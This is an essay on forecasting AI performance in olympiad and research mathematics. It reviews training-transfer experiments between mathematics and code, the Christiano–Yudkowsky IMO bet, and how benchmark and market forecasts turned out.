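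A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 6.7 doublings from 90 minutes. By the formula, machines starting at 90 minutes in July 2025 would reach this length in March 2027 with a three-month doubling time, in October 2027 with four months, and in the middle of 2029 with seven.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, provides a partial test of this forecast. For its second batch, researchers contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. Four AI systems each had 24 hours and no human help, and expert referees marked the anonymized solutions. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil did best, solving six of the ten problems. ProofCouncil is a scaffold from a team led by ETH Zurich, and it mainly used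 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Between them, the four systems solved seven problems.

Most contributors also estimated how long their problem takes people.

| Problem | Human time | Result in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Several days; a few hours for an expert who knows certain papers | Three systems passed |
| Discrete geometry | Fairly short with knowledge of an earlier proof; possibly years without it | Three systems passed |
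| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | No system made substantial progress |
| Random processes (stochastic equations) | Four to five weeks for a group | One system solved it by a new method |

The last problem took people more than a month, and a machine solved it in the first year after Litt's comment, earlier than any of the three rates predicts. But one success doesn't establish a horizon of a month. The metric geometry problem took its contributor the equivalent of three or four full days, and no system solved it. On the discrete geometry problem, the successful systems adapted the earlier proof, so the task was short for them, though it might have taken years for someone who had never seen that proof. A model trained on most of the literature can skip much of the time people spend finding the relevant result or technique.

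The sample was also biased against the AI systems, because the organisers had chosen problems that several slightly weaker models failed to solve in preliminary tests. According to a preliminary analysis by the ETH team, the systems were "missing one more critical and unexpected idea" in some of the three problems that none of them solved. Hard olympiad combinatorics problems pose the same difficulty.

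Four months later, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems, according to results First Proof (2026) announced in October. ProofCouncil now mainly used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of the problems without the scaffold. Each of the ten was solved by at least one system. The proofs could be up to 12 pages long, but a mathematician had still chosen, stated and solved each problem beforehand. The test therefore left out much of what makes research take months, such as finding a question worth asking.

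First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) also lists a system built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had scored 35 and 42 points on the 2026 IMO in private tests, but every solution this system submitted to First Proof contained major errors.

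## Does training on one domain improve the other?

Developers have usually trained their best models on both programming and mathematics, so contest scores can't show whether training on one makes a model better at the other. To find out, researchers train one copy of a model on mathematics alone and another copy on code alone, then test both copies on both subjects. If the copy trained on code gets better at mathematics, researchers call the improvement "transfer".

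### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It compares a group of attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16. If an attempt's reward is r, usually 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, training encourages or discourages it in proportion to

A = (r − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, A is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 fail, r equals m every time and the model learns nothing from the problem.

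A model can't learn directly from hard combinatorics problems that it never solves, but training in another field might improve it enough to solve a few of them, and direct training could start from there.

In the clearest test, reported in *Magistral* (2025), training on either mathematics or programming considerably improved performance on the other. The paper is the French company Mistral's account of its first reasoning model. Mistral trained one copy of a 24-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems and another only on programming problems. Mathematics training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 32.2% to 62.5%, and code training raised it to 49.7%. On LiveCodeBench, mathematics training raised the score from 22.7% to 38.3%, and code training raised it to 42.7%.

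Other experiments cover only part of this design or use weaker models. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 49,000 mathematics problems, and then on 8,520 programming problems. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) trained the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics only. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan et al., 2025) used two versions of the older Qwen2.5-7B: a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, also trained to follow instructions.

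The table gives the change in each score in percentage points. Li and colleagues measure mathematics with MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and code with the average score on HumanEval and a similar test, MBPP. The other rows use LiveCodeBench and the AIME (2024 for *Magistral*, 2025 for the rest).

| Source | Starting model | Mathematics training: mathematics | Mathematics training: code | Code training: mathematics | Code training: code |
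|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 24B | +30.3 | +15.6 | +17.5 | +20.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B | +13.5 | +6.8 | −0.8 (after mathematics) | +7.4 (after mathematics) |
| Chen and colleagues | 14B | +13.2 | +5.5 | +0.5 (after mathematics) | +2.5 (after mathematics) |
| Huan and colleagues | 14B | +28.7 | +10.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | 7B, base | +19.6 | −6.9 | −5.6 | +6.5 |
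| Li and colleagues | 7B, instruct | +3.6 | −7.0 | +3.0 | +3.4 |

### Is transfer equally large in both directions?

A forecast from programming contests to the IMO depends on transfer from code to mathematics. In Mistral's experiment, training on code raised the AIME score by 17.5 points, and training on mathematics raised the LiveCodeBench score by 15.6. Relative to the gains from direct training, however, transfer from code to mathematics was weaker than the reverse. Code training produced 58% of the AIME gain from mathematics training, while mathematics training produced 78% of the LiveCodeBench gain from code training. The AIME figures cover only 30 questions, so 17.5 points is about five questions, and the comparison might come out differently on another year's exam.

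Most of the other evidence also suggests that code helps mathematics less than mathematics helps code. Chen and colleagues found that code training after mathematics training raised programming scores but barely changed AIME scores. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports the same for models given 4,000 more rounds of code training after a mathematics stage. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the mathematics stage may already have produced any improvement that code training would otherwise have brought.

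Separate runs avoid this problem. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) compares them and finds that code-only training gave the best programming scores but generalised much less well than mathematics-only training. In *ROSS* (2026), models relearned from their own earlier attempts instead of through ordinary reinforcement learning. The mathematics run raised every programming score measured. The code run lowered the 2025 AIME score by 1.77 points but raised the 2026 AIME score by 1.61 and the score on an HMMT contest by 2.70. Each AIME change amounts to about half a question on a 30-question exam.

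The asymmetry also appears when models learn to choose the best of several candidate answers, which matters for any system that writes many proofs and submits one. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that training models to choose between mathematics answers also made them better at choosing between programs, while training on programs brought only marginal and unstable gains in mathematics. One proposed reason is that limited tests let some faulty programs pass, which makes the reward for code noisier than the reward for a numerical answer.

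Training on code thus seems to help with short-answer mathematics, but less than the same effort spent on mathematics would. If a developer announces a programming gain from code training alone, forecasters should expect a smaller gain in mathematics, and perhaps none if the model has already trained heavily on mathematics.

### When the gain shrinks or reverses

Li and colleagues' base model got worse at math after training on code, and vice versa. This was partly because code training made the format of its answers to other kinds of questions inconsistent, so the grading program often couldn't extract them.

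Another of their tests shows how much the prompt template can affect scores. They trained the instruct model on logic puzzles, using a fixed template that told it where to put its reasoning and its answer. The trained model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with that template, but 1.8% with the usual template for Qwen models. It can't have lost nearly all its mathematical ability between the two tests, so a change of a few points in the table may reflect only formatting.

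The averages also include some odd results. After mathematics training, the base model's score rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP. Both tests consist of short programming tasks, so this is hard to interpret as a change in programming skill. After code training, the instruct model's AIME score rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, a difference of one question.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took more care over formatting. They trained until scores on held-out problems levelled off, by which point a model should have learned the required format, and repeated the experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model that followed instructions better. Their dataset, Guru, covers mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and program simulation, and each single-subject run used 3,000 examples.

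In one study, training on other subjects readily improved results on the easier mathematics and programming tests, such as MATH500 and HumanEval. It helped much less with the AIME and LiveCodeBench, and hardly at all with the tests on which the starting model did worst. This weakens the case for using progress in programming to forecast progress in olympiad combinatorics, since transfer was weakest on the problems hardest for the model.

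Training on harder mathematics problems didn't improve coding performance. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the model's AIME score rose by 5.9 points, but its HumanEval score fell by 9.2 points and its LiveCodeBench score barely changed.

Transfer also depends on the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one improved while the other got worse. A forecaster therefore can't assume that transfer measured in one model family will be similar in another.

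They also tested extrapolation by fitting curves to the scores from the first 200 steps of training and using them to predict the scores at step 350 of the same run, after nearly twice as much computation. For models trained on mathematics, with or without some code, the predictions were reliable on mathematics tests but less so on programming and planning tests.

### Skills from pretraining

Transfer may occur because models already have most of the relevant skills before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, includes a great deal of mathematics and code. On this view, reinforcement learning in almost any subject makes models use those skills more reliably. Cheng, Hao and colleagues proposed this because performance on mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, improved with training on other subjects. Performance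 on logic, tables and simulation, which are rarer in that data, improved little without direct training.

If this is right, training on subjects that have little to do with mathematics should help about as much as training on code. Li and colleagues' logic puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie, are a good test. Training on these puzzles raised the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 68.4%, whereas training on code lowered it to 50.8%.

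In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained on ordinary chat requests, and another model scored their replies. The trained models improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models trained on mathematics with checked answers. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even random rewards improved mathematics scores, mainly in Qwen models. Gains that random rewards can produce don't come from the content of the training problems.

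These results suggest that an experiment on transfer needs a third copy of the model, trained on something unrelated. Without one, we can't tell whether Mistral's 17.5-point gain depended on training on code or whether any reinforcement learning would have produced it. The suspicion about Qwen models doesn't apply to Mistral's result, because the company used its own model.

Repeated sampling offers another way to test the explanation. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves the problem at least once in N attempts with probability

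1 − (1 − p)^N

If training only makes existing skills more reliable, the starting model should catch up with the trained one when both get enough attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues often saw this in mathematics, where the trained model did better with one attempt but worse with 1,024. But in programming, Chen and colleagues' trained 7-billion-parameter model stayed about ten points ahead even at 1,024 attempts, and it solved 53 LiveCodeBench problems that the starting model had failed 64 times each.

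The programming result is probably more reliable than the AIME result, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A working program is much harder to guess. Reinforcement learning can therefore probably do more than make existing skills more reliable, but Chen and colleagues' final model had trained on both programming and mathematics, so its new abilities may not have come from transfer.

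Pretraining on code can also affect mathematical ability. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes controlled experiments on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Stand-alone programs improved programming at the expense of complex mathematics. Text that mixed code or mathematics with explanation better accounted for the reasoning gains that developers often attribute to code. This suggests that written explanations of why a contest algorithm works may help mathematics more than the accepted programs do.

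### Longer reasoning

Training might also transfer because it teaches a model to think for longer, which would help in any subject. Mistral compared many versions of a trained model with slightly altered parameters and found that average reward rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of output length. Chen and colleagues also saw length and scores rise together over time. When they raised the limit on output length from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, their smaller model's average output grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens, and its AIME score rose from 55% to 62%.

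Output length can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Guru experiments, training on mathematics made outputs longer but training on code made them shorter, and performance on mathematics still improved with training on other subjects.

Models trained by imitation are a stronger counterexample. Huan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-14B to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, including its long reasoning. This copy scored 52.0% on the 2024 AIME, close to the 55.7% of the copy trained by reinforcement learning. But its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, while the other copy's rose to 40.6%. Both had learned to reason well about mathematics from the same problems, so the training method determined whether the skill carried over to code. A programming gain that comes from imitating solutions may therefore be weak evidence of progress in mathematics, so forecasters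 should ask how a developer achieved the score.

### Habits and choice of strategy

Checking work and going back to fix mistakes are useful in both programming and mathematics, so a model that learns these habits in one might apply them in the other. The evidence for this is indirect. Huan and colleagues looked at which words became more likely after training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning mainly affected words that connect steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed many words unrelated to the task. A model may write "but" when it spots an error, though the word can also appear without a correction. A direct test would count the corrections in a model's work on the second subject and check whether the improvement in that subject disappears when the model can't make them.

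Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied how mathematics training affects a model's choice of method. They had Qwen3-14B answer each of 240 questions 16 times before the training and 16 times after, and grouped the solutions by their main strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drops on programming tests.

One programming task was to find all places where one pattern occurs close to another. Before training, all 16 of the model's solutions compared the occurrences pair by pair. After the model had trained only on mathematics, 11 of 16 solutions used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the range it has to search.

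Overall, 12.7% of the solutions after training used a strategy that was missing from the 16 solutions sampled before training. These strategies aren't necessarily new, because a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 samples.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues developed a mathematical model of this process, in which a system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that before training, a system would pick strategy A for a new problem with probability 50%, B with 30% and C with 20%, and that training on other problems then favours A and B. In the limiting case of the theory, C disappears and A and B stay in the same proportion, so A rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. The chance of picking the right strategy therefore rises from 30% to 37.5% if only B works on the new problem, but falls from 20% to zero if only C works.

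The model is simplified, but it can explain why the same training helps with some problems and hurts with others. It also suggests a particular risk for olympiad combinatorics. Training that concentrates a system on its most successful strategies could raise its average score while making it less likely to find an unusual construction, like the one in the 2025 tiling problem.

Skills from pretraining are the best supported of the three explanations, because unrelated training produced similar gains. Longer reasoning probably contributes when reinforcement learning produces it. Shared habits of checking are a plausible explanation but still have little evidence behind them, although there is better evidence that training changes which strategies a model chooses.

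### From short answers to proofs

These experiments measure something quite far from olympiad combinatorics. Mistral removed proof problems from its training data because a computer couldn't check the solutions, and Chen and colleagues did the same. The mathematics tests in the table accept a correct number without a supporting argument, so they don't show whether code training makes a model better at writing proofs. The large differences between answer scores and proof scores in early 2025 are a reason not to assume it does.

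Limited evidence by topic comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that mathematics training improved programming in every topic they examined, with especially large gains in counting and combinatorics. However, this is transfer from mathematics to code rather than the reverse, and combinatorics in programming is mostly counting.

The models in the table are also small, with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. Leading developers train much larger ones with far more computation. In larger models, training on one subject might improve the other more because the models have more skills to draw on, or less because their developers have already trained them heavily on both. The second possibility also applies to Chen and colleagues' models, which started from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's developers had trained it on both mathematics and code, so even Chen and colleagues'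 mathematics-only training built on earlier training in programming.

### Whether developers trained for the olympiad

Transfer from programming may have mattered little for the 2025 mathematics gold medals. OpenAI and Google both emphasised general methods. But Google also trained its version of Gemini on data that included theorem proving, and gave it worked solutions to earlier problems. NVIDIA later trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on proofs too.

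A developer can use one learning algorithm for programming, chemistry and olympiad proofs, and still train the model on thousands of olympiad proofs. OpenAI's statement rules out a system built only for the IMO, but it doesn't specify how much of the training consisted of similar problems. If much of it did, the medal shows that the method works well when a developer applies it to proofs, but provides little evidence that training on other subjects improved the model's proofs.

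A forecaster in early 2025 would have needed to estimate both when training on programming would make models good enough at proofs as a side effect, and when developers would find a usable reward for proofs and train on them directly. Direct training came first at Google, and probably at OpenAI too, since its researcher Wei called proof-writing a separate advance.

Of Mistral's two copies, the one trained on code scored higher on LiveCodeBench (42.7% against 38.3%) but almost 13 points lower on the AIME. A forecaster who knew only the LiveCodeBench scores, and not what each copy had been trained on, would have wrongly expected the code-trained copy to be better at mathematics too.

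## How past forecasts turned out

The clearest example of extrapolating from programming to olympiad combinatorics is a 2022 comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The commenter had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest considered harder than the IMO. They cited AlphaCode's progress on coding problems and gave a probability of over 50% that AI would be able to solve combinatorics problems in the IMO's two easy slots, Problems 1 and 4, by 2024.

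The contests from 2022 to 2024 had only one such problem, Problem 1 of 2022. It starts with a row of n aluminium and n bronze coins in any order. Each move shifts the unbroken run of same-metal coins containing the k-th coin to the left end. Contestants had to find every n and k for which the first n coins always end up the same metal. A short program can simulate this process, so the problem suits extrapolation from programming well. In 2023 and 2024, the easy problems came from algebra, number theory and geometry.

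The coin problem can't show whether the forecast was right, because solutions were online soon after the contest and a model that solved it later might have been recalling one. The next new problem of this kind was Problem 1 of 2025, about sunny lines. The unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google solved it that July, about half a year after the end of 2024, while six publicly available models averaged 0.9 points out of 7. The forecast was therefore at worst about half a year too optimistic. Its reasoning has held up less well, because the systems that solved the problem were language models writing proofs, not programs that generated and filtered candidates as AlphaCode did.

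### The bet on a gold medal

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how predictable AI progress is and wanted a question on which their forecasts would differ. They settled on whether an AI system built before the contest would win IMO gold under contest time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI system would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

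Christiano first put the chance of gold at 4%. He raised it after reviewing the 2011 to 2020 contests and imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would have done. Gold seemed unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and fairly plausible in 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. A developer could also try every year until the contest was easy.

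His main reason for doubt was that the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard method, looked very hard for machines. But he described the forecast as an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with "~no trend to extrapolate". Yudkowsky thought that theorem proving had a lot of untapped potential and that one new technique might be enough to realize it. He would not have been surprised by a series of breakthroughs in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024.

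AI reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. One reader of the bet thought that OpenAI's announcement didn't yet meet the bet's standards, but Google's result that month was officially graded. Another reader later reported that a prediction market on the bet had resolved to "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed the outcome. A page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, shows "N/A" instead. That doesn't change who won the bet, since its terms were met.

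Christiano had proposed scoring the bet in bits. If two people give an outcome probabilities p and q, and it happens, the first person's lead is

log2(p/q)

Yudkowsky leads Christiano by log2(0.16/0.08), or exactly 1 bit, because an AI system won gold. If none had, Christiano would have led by log2(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain nearly eight times as much as he could lose. Their expected scores would have been equal if the true probability of gold was about 11.6%.

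Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's by one bit, a small margin on a question that people often treat as a test of their two worldviews. Christiano at first wrote that someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. A commenter objected that neither had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that such an update would be unreasonable. Events with a probability of 8% should happen about one time in twelve, so a single surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

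Yudkowsky's forecast also looks less impressive on an absolute scale. A forecaster who gives probability p to something that then happens receives a penalty of log2(1/p) bits. Yudkowsky's penalty was 2.6 bits and Christiano's was 3.6. The penalty would have been 1 bit for someone who said 50%, and 1.7 bits for a reader who guessed 30% from intuition alone.

### Forecasts of mathematics scores

Mathematics benchmarks show errors about pace more clearly, because scores can measure how far a forecast missed. In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%.

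The same forecasters had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Models reached roughly the level forecast for 2025 three years early. Steinhardt had found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, so his own expectations would have been even further off.

The forecasters' interface may have contributed to the error, because it limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the 2026 score without that limit, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast.

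The size of the error also depends on timing. Almost all the improvement came from one language model, Minerva, whose developers published its score on the day the forecasts closed. If they had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When progress comes in large jumps, a forecast for a fixed date can be too high or too low even if the forecaster judges the general pace well.

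Forecasts for the second year were much better. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023, and the result, 69.6%, fell at its 41st percentile. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was similar. Steinhardt (2023) explains in *AI forecasting two years in* that he had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, and estimated how much each might add. His list left out one source, the additional general text that larger models would be trained on.

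These forecasters had an advantage over those of 2021, because they had already seen the jump to 50% and only had to predict a further 19 points. Hypermind's forecasters also did well on MATH in the second year. But they again badly underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so the jump on MATH had not led them to correct their forecasts on every benchmark.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about future risks and technology. They included subject experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

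| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts outscored the superforecasters by 1.9 bits on the IMO question, by the measure used for the bet. That was almost twice Yudkowsky's lead over Christiano. The experts' forecast of 8.6% was close to Christiano's, so his doubts were common among experts.

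The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions settled so far. Both groups overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air, so their errors on AI don't come from a general habit of expecting too little change.

On those 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the existing trend. Assuming no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would have failed on the IMO question, and the trend rule could hardly be applied there because in 2022 there was no series of AI scores on the IMO to continue.

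Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* supports the idea that an existing trend helps forecasters. The survey's median forecasts were basically right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close for two other benchmarks. For Cybench, a set of computer security problems, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Many respondents based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the test seemed and didn't extrapolate the trend in its scores.

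Some later forecasts about mathematics were still too cautious. In January 2026, a forecaster predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the same forecaster decided about half a year later that the prediction had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous. Such a forecast is harder to judge than one about a contest score because the outcome depends on editors, referees and how an AI's contribution is defined.

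### Forecasts of programming scores

Extrapolating from programming depends on predicting how fast AI will improve at programming, and people underestimated that too. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. No model had solved any of them in the benchmark's original test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median expert forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

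The experts thus appear to have been off by about five years, but the score comes from only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the top four models had previously solved one problem each and, together, three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is four more than any one of those models but only two more than all of them combined.

The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems out of 15. GPT-5.2 solved five, which gives a Wilson interval of 15% to 58%, so its underlying success rate could have been only slightly above the forecast. The benchmark regularly changes its problems and the question counts the highest score, so a single favourable set can raise the result. The experts underestimated the highest score, but they may have underestimated the models' ability by less.

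Forecasts for the IOI were closer. On Metaculus, qumeric (2022) asked *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* in Informatics. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, the same month as o3's gold-level result on the 2024 problems. The community's forecast was 28 November 2025, almost ten months later. That is a modest error for a question that opened in September 2022, although Metaculus users could update their forecasts as new results appeared.

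In December 2024, Manifold traders gave a 45% chance that an AI system would win IMO gold before IOI gold. They evidently didn't expect AI progress in programming to stay reliably ahead of progress in mathematics. Which gold came first still depends on whether results on old problems count.

One extrapolation based on how long problems take people came closer than most of these forecasts. After the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, a participant in an online discussion used a scale of human time with school mathematics at 1, IMO problems at 100 and typical research problems at 10,000. The participant placed GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10, which implied that GPT-5 would reach the IMO. They found this conclusion uncomfortable and suspected that a shortage of written examples of such long reasoning might prevent it. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a few weeks after another OpenAI model had earned gold.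 GPT-5 itself got 38% of the marks in MathArena's IMO test, so the extrapolation was roughly right about the date but too optimistic about that model.

### What the betting markets added

Prediction markets gave much higher probabilities of gold than the forecasters of 2022 did, though mainly after AI systems had begun to do well. A Manifold market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet stood at 58% shortly after it opened in 2022, before one reader bet it down to 40%. That early price would have scored far better than either man's forecast, but it is weak evidence that the traders had insight. The reader thought 58% was too high but complained that betting against gold would tie up play money for years, which discourages people from correcting a price they think is wrong.

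In July 2024, the market price jumped by 20 points and then by 30 as news of AlphaProof's silver-level score came out. A commenter on *AI achieves silver-medal standard* (2024) gave the price as 69% and calculated that Yudkowsky could already expect to win more than half a bit. In early 2025, some traders bought at 91% after learning that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. One trader noted that the system had only just missed gold the year before, and another warned that combinatorics was "the real beast".

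The next table compares forecasts of gold-medal performance by AI. The questions differ slightly, since some cover only the 2025 contest and others cover any contest up to the end of 2025.

| Forecast | Date | Probability of gold | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | 2022 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
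| Yudkowsky | 2022 | 16% | 2.6 |
| Manifold traders, any contest to 2025 | July 2024 | 69% | 0.5 |
| Manifold traders, 2025 contest | December 2024 | 68% | 0.6 |

The traders knew that a machine had come within a point of a gold medal, and they had to predict only one year ahead. Their low penalties therefore don't show that they were better forecasters than the people who made predictions in 2022.

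Reports differ on what people expected just before the 2025 contest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recalls that prediction markets considered gold unlikely that year. A copy of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* from before it resolved shows a 69% chance. Prices may have fallen later, or the recollection may refer to other markets. One Manifold trader had noted that real-money markets were at about 30%, and another replied that those probably required an open-source system.

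The open-source requirement makes a large difference to the dates. When the bet began, Metaculus forecasters had a median of 2039 for a version of the challenge that required open source. By March 2025, the median for Metaculus's IMO question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), was 2026, with half the probability between 2025 and 2028. In July 2026, the system based on Nemotron passed the gold cutoff with official grading. If that system counts as open source, the March 2025 median was correct and the original median was 13 years too late.

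One trader pointed out that leading language models had scored under 5% on the USAMO in spring 2025, and another couldn't see how this fitted with their strong results elsewhere. USAMO entrants are marked on their proofs, while most of the strong results were for final answers.

### Which problems would fall

Several forecasters who were wrong about the pace were right about which problems would take AI longest to solve. Christiano specified in advance that he would count Problem 6 as the hardest, unless it was a geometry problem, or it was an algebra problem and Problem 3 was a combinatorics problem. In either case, he would count Problem 3 as the hardest.

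The rule picks Problem 6 in 2022 and 2025 and Problem 3 in 2023 and 2024. The choice mattered in 2024, when AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3. A forecaster who had named Problem 6 would have seen a machine solve it, but too slowly to count under the bet's time limit. The 2025 pick was a tiling problem. In *openai claiming gold medal results*, a discussion started by Jiang (2025), another participant noted that OpenAI's system had produced no solution to it.

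AI systems won gold, which Christiano had given an 8% chance, but none solved the hardest problem, which he had given a 4% chance. His figures imply that if an AI system won gold, there was at least a 50% chance that it would not solve the hardest problem. In the 2021 discussion, he had also put the chance of a perfect score at about 20% if an AI system won gold. The first systems to win gold solved five of the six problems.

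Others disagreed at the time about the hardest problem. One commenter expected an AI system to solve it before winning gold, because the contest's organisers don't choose problems for being hard for machines. For example, an inequality in three variables may take a person hours to solve, while a suitable program can solve it in one line. Christiano accepted that this was a weakness in his rule and that such a problem might appear in the hardest slot in one of the four years, but no such problem decided the forecast.

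The jury member was more accurate than either of them. The 2015 IMO had two geometry problems, an easy combinatorics problem, two other easier problems of types that suit machines, and a combinatorics problem in slot 6. The jury member argued that a specialised system might score 35 points on such a paper without coming close to solving problem 6. The AI systems that won gold in 2025 scored exactly 35, missing only a combinatorics problem in slot 6. But they were general language models, while the jury member had imagined a collection of dedicated solvers and expected gold to be much harder for general models.

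The geometry part of that argument also proved correct. In 2022, the jury member thought that once someone had translated the problems, existing algebraic methods could solve most IMO geometry. Two years later, researchers combined one such method with AlphaGeometry and solved 27 of 30 past problems, slightly more than an average gold medallist.

A small Manifold market from December 2024, *Will there be 2 or more combinatorics problems on IMO 2025*, quantified the belief that combinatorics would hold AI systems back. It combined the question in its title with whether an AI system would win gold.

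| | AI wins gold | No AI gold | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more combinatorics problems | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Fewer than two | 37% | 13% | 74% |

The last column is the price for gold divided by the total for its row, so 25/(25 + 24) gives 51%. These prices put the odds of gold about 2.7 times as high with fewer than two combinatorics problems as with two or more. The four prices together imply a 62% or so chance of gold, while the separate market on gold was at 68% on the same page. Differences of a few points between such prices therefore mean little, but the 23-point difference between the rows probably reflects a real belief among traders.

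If Problem 1 of 2025 counts as combinatorics as well as geometry, the exam had two combinatorics problems, and AI systems still won gold. Traders had priced this outcome at 25%. They would have priced it at about 31% if they had treated the number of combinatorics problems and an AI gold as unrelated, so assuming a link lowered their log score by roughly 0.3 bits.

Forecasters were right that hard combinatorics was an obstacle, but the number of combinatorics problems was a poor measure of it. The 2024 and 2025 IMO papers each had two, but in 2025 only one was hard. A market on whether the paper would have two combinatorics problems with a MOHS rating of at least 35 would have tested the belief better. In his preview for Epoch AI, Burnham found only three such papers in the ten contests up to 2024.

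His preview, published shortly before the 2025 contest, also gave probabilities for what AI systems would do. He distinguished formal provers such as AlphaProof from language models, and hard problems that reward persistence from those that require a creative idea.

| Burnham's forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | No published result |
| A language model solves three problems, for bronze or silver | 60% | Two solved five and won gold |
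| A language model solves Problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% | Two solved Problem 3 |
| AlphaProof solves a problem creatively | 5% | No published result |

Burnham made both of his forecasts about AlphaProof conditional on Google publishing a result. Google did not publish one, as he had suspected might happen, so neither forecast can be scored. He was wrong to expect that a formal prover was more likely to win gold, since Google won gold with a language model.

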